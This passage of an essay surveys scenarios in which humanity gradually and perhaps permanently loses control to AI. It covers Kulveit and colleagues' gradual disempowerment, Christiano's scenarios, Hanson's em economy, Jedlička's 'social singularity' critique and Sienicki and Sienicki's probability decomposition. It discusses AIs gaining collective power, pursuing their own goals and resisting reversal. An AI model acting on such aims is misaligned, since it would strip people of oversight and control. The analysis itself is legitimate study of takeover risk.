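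| Ascended economy | Lost | People remain the final owners | Lost over companies | In danger once companies are superintelligent | Growth for its own sake | Only for the worst ending |
| Whimper | Not discussed | Kept on paper | Lost | Mostly kept for a time | Whatever is easy to measure | Yes |
| Bang | Not discussed | Lost | Lost | Probably lost | Whatever the AIs seek | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Lost | Shrinks | Lost even if only humans vote | Possibly lost | Whatever spreads best among AIs | No |

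### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks the people in these stories are too passive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) examines the work of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that every feedback loop in both scenarios makes matters worse. He also argues that they leave out most of the conflict and organised resistance that accompanied earlier technologies, and that they assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere.

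Jedlička points out that people act on their beliefs about a technology, whether or not those beliefs are true. A healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the cause. Jedlička expects some people to defend AI because they work for the companies that make it or have grown attached to an AI companion. Others may form a movement against it because they have lost their jobs or resent machines that tell them what to do. The outcome would also differ between Europe, China and the United States, which have very different laws and institutions.

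He calls one possible result a *social singularity*, a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, such as an intelligence explosion. Protests and new regulations count only if they are powerful enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI. A social singularity could come first and prevent the technological one, in which case runaway AI would not happen because people had predicted it.

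The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate, and they propose taxes, rules on human oversight and stronger democratic procedures. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because those who resist will lose out to those who don't. Christiano had said the same about states that slow down. Neither Jedlička nor his opponents offer much evidence on whether this is true, though much depends on it.

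Jedlička's examples of resistance had mixed results. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, but he grants that the direct effects were often short-lived. Hollywood's writers won rules on the use of AI by striking in 2023. The strike worked because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of power. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early on, before most people felt much harm.

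Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, that nobody can predict when a revolt would come, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before one does.

His objection also applies to Hanson's forecast, but Hanson had allowed for it by describing only what was likely if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. Hanson's 2008 warning that people can start a total war by expecting one follows the same logic as the run on the bank. A successful backlash would prevent the em economy without showing that Hanson was wrong about its economics. But the backlash would have to come before ems were common, because a human parliament could not keep up with them.

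### What would make the loss permanent?

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) demand evidence for permanent disempowerment, which accounts of gradual decline often take for granted. They define it as the loss of both meaningful human influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining that influence. People could be permanently disempowered and still be alive and prosperous.

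Anyone who predicts that humans will gradually and permanently lose control has to explain why people would hand over important decisions, why their influence would then decline, and why they could never restore it. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next. For example, people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to take them back. Even a long failure to regain influence would not prove that regaining it was impossible.

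Sienicki and Sienicki do not dismiss the danger, though. They divide the probability of a permanent disaster into two parts:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization or permanent disempowerment. C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and Q is the chance of avoiding E if C happens. The last term covers cases such as gradual disempowerment, in which people permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that C has a probability of 10%, Q is 80% and the last term is 5%. The probability of E is then 2% plus 5%, or 7%, whereas counting only catastrophes would give 2%. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate none of these numbers, but they insist that dropping the last term means assuming it is zero.

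Later accounts also argue that trouble doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities. If those abilities grow faster than people's ability to control them, the gap widens however smoothly both grow. Regulators and engineers made aviation, nuclear energy and medicine safer, but institutions can improve every year and still fall behind AI. A widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, since the safeguards may have started with a large margin.

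Kulveit and colleagues say the loss could be effectively irreversible. One of their reasons is that dependence on AI makes it hard to go back, though people sometimes accept enormous losses when they think their country is in danger. A stronger reason is that automated police and armies would make revolt impossible. Christiano gave another reason on the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, those AIs are collectively much more powerful than humans, and nearly everyone who does anything in the world will oppose a return to the old arrangement.

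Christiano's reason applies only if the AIs have goals of their own and act on them. If they stay obedient, as they may in gradual disempowerment, their owners could still order a reversal, but no company or country would want to go first. That reluctance can last a long time, though governments have sometimes overcome it, for example by agreeing to give up weapons that each would have liked to keep.

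By some measures, Hanson's forecast meets the requirement that human losses be permanent. Human wages would stay low for as long as machines were cheaper. Once humans owned less than 3% of the world's wealth, they could regain their old share only by investing better than ems for a long time or by taking what ems owned. Winning back political control from a trillion voters would be just as hard. But Hanson made no forecast beyond the short em era, so he did not show that any of these losses would be permanent.

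Whether humanity loses anything in Hanson's forecast depends partly on who counts as part of humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the end of the human species as an existential disaster on the assumption that no successors would carry on humanity's prospects. They accept that anyone who allows for successors would have to define continuity and change the classification to match. Hanson does allow for successors. If ems are humanity's descendants, humanity still runs the world in his forecast, and only its biological branch has lost power.
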